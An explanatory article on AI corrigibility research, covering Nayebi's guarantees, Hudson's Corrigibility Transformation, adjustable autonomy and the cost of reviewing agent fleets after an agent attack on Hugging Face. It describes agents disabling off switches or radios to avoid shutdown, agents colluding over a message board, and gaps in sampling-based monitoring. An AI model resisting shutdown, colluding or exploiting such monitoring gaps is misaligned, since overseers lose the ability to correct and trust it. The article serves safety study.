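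| Objective | Possible scores | Weight | Most the agent can gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for human approval | −1 or 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tell the truth | −1 or 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Avoid closing off future options | −1 to 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Do the task | −1 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent loses 20 points for acting without approval and can gain at most 18 from the other four objectives, so it always waits for approval.

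Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. Each new agent receives an exact copy of the five objectives and must pass them on to any agent it creates. In practice, agents will make errors in learning the objectives and in planning. Nayebi's theorem limits the chance that an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, and this limit is proportional to the size of the errors.

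That limit is much weaker than it sounds. For task scores between −1 and 1, the theorem requires each safety objective to outweigh the lower ones by a margin larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ sets how much later rewards count. The fourth objective's margin is smaller than its own weight, while the sum is more than four times that weight. The requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care less than a ninth as much about the next step as about the current one. The theorem also multiplies the errors by a factor that grows with the number of steps. At γ = 0.1, the factor is 111 for three steps and more than a billion for ten. Real agents might fail far less often than the limit allows, but the theorem offers little assurance about a robot that makes thousands of decisions.

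Inheritance also covers only the agents that an agent creates. OpenAI launched the successor that took over PHASEONE10841's work in July, so an inheritance rule would not have applied to it. The rule also would not apply when a robot in the invented hospital persuades another to hold a lift, because the first robot has not created an agent.

If someone tampers with an agent, people would want to check whether it is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no general method can do this for every agent over unlimited time. With such a method, one could determine whether any computer program ever finishes, by building an agent that runs the program and misbehaves only if the program finishes, then checking that agent. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

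Nayebi argues, however, that an efficient randomised check can decide whether an agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, without revealing the agent's code or users' data. If a robot made ten decisions an hour, for example, a check of its next 1,000 decisions would cover only about four days. If the check sampled possible runs, it could also miss rare violations. A sample of 10,000 runs would miss a failure that occurs in one run in a million about 99% of the time.

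A corrigible agent can still do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, and he guarantees benefit only by assuming that the human switches the agent off whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping.

### Removing the reason to resist

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts from the agent's existing goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. Simple fixes tend to backfire. In one example, an agent on a grid has to cross a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the request. If the designers forbid the agent to refuse shutdown, it goes out of its way to press the button. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it tries to trigger requests.

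Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any correction at no cost. Disabling the switch then becomes a waste of effort. Next, the agent receives a reward for each action equal to what it predicts the action would achieve if it refused all corrections, whether or not it actually refuses them. Finally, it gets a small bonus for accepting. In symbols,

reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts

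where Q is the predicted value of taking action a in state s under the original goal, and δ is the bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward, which it receives before it carries out the action.

Suppose an invented robot can go straight to a ward or first disable its radio so that nobody can recall it. With a bonus of 0.1, its scores might be:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
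|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse recall | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept recall | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the radio first, refuse recall | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the radio first, accept recall | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, accepting recall is a disadvantage because the staff may stop the delivery. Under the transformed goal, the best choice is to go straight there and accept recall. Hudson proves that the transformation works for almost any goal that doesn't include its own survival, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone asks for a correction. In his grid experiments on shutdown, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did.

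This suits implicit goals better than the off-switch game does, because the agent doesn't need to know or care what people really want. Staff who forgot about patients can still correct the agent, but only once they discover the omission, and Hudson notes that an agent may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. It may also block a correction by accident. An agent that accepts changes through an official channel will also accept bad ones from whoever controls that channel.

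Hudson extends the method in two ways for agents that create other agents, which he calls secondary agents. The agent can also refuse corrections to its secondary agents without penalty, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. It also receives a penalty, larger than any possible gain on its task, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible or that would create incorrigible agents itself. The proof assumes that the designers already know which actions create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests, as a short-term approximation, counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss a robot that leaves a note recommending lift-holding to whichever robot reads it next.

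### Passing control between agents and people

Nayebi's ideal agent asks permission for everything, so people would again spend more than four hours checking for every hour the invented fleet works. Adjustable autonomy avoids much of this work by letting a robot make routine decisions itself and hand a decision to a person when it is unsure. Staff can also take over without being asked, then return control once the problem is solved.

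Each handover takes time, because the person has to notice the request, understand the situation and answer. In the lift example with payoffs of +4 and −6, asking staff who err 10% of the time is worth 1.5 if they answer immediately. Suppose each minute of delay reduces that value by 0.25, and one member of staff takes an average of 30 seconds per question and so can answer at most 120 an hour. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and answering times, the average delay in hours is 1/(120 − questions per hour).

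| Questions per hour | Average delay | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 0.75 |
| 110 | 6 minutes | 0 |
| 120 | Grows without limit | Negative |

The fleet reaches 110 questions an hour when each of its 100 robots asks 1.1 questions an hour. Above that rate, a robot does better to switch itself off than to ask. With payoffs of +6 and −4, the same delay would lead it to act without permission. Each robot would ask if it were alone, but the delay caused by the others' questions gives it a reason not to. The staff's attention is a shared resource, like the lift, so even robots that never meet can make one another less corrigible.

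The staff could answer faster, but probably less accurately. At 100 questions an hour, halving the answering time would cut the delay to about 26 seconds. But if that raised the error rate from 10% to 35%, the value of asking would fall from 0.75 to about 0.14.

The robots could instead wait for a limited time and then take a safe default action, which has to depend on where each robot is. A robot outside a lift can stay there, but for one already in the doorway, stopping is the worst thing to do. A robot with an urgent load might have no safe default.

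Delay matters less if robots ask only about difficult decisions, but then they have to recognise which ones are difficult. A robot that has confidently adopted the goal of holding a lift won't ask about it, and the staff can't take over until they notice. Adjustable autonomy therefore helps more with decisions an agent is unsure about than with goals it no longer questions.

### The cost of reviewing a large group

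People can also let agents proceed and review their actions later, but this can take a lot of work, as the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free model credits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged one million, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all.

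The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in. They later received 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board, and substantially revised their report. They couldn't question the main model involved. They published on 26 August, six weeks after Hugging Face had locked out the last of the agents, so a review like this can help prevent another attack but comes too late to stop one in progress.

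Reviewing only some of the agents would take less work, but it can miss a problem that still involves only a few agents. If three of the 100 invented robots were holding lifts, a random sample of ten would include none of them 73% of the time. Sampling also removes context that reviewers may need. Wijk and colleagues found messages hard to interpret in isolation and often had to trace them back to the agents that wrote and read them.

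The AI analysts that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the agents in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, which may have made those agents' reasoning look better than it was. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying but couldn't rule it out, partly because reading about agents that colluded might have encouraged the analysts to do the same. They expected a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but said an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.
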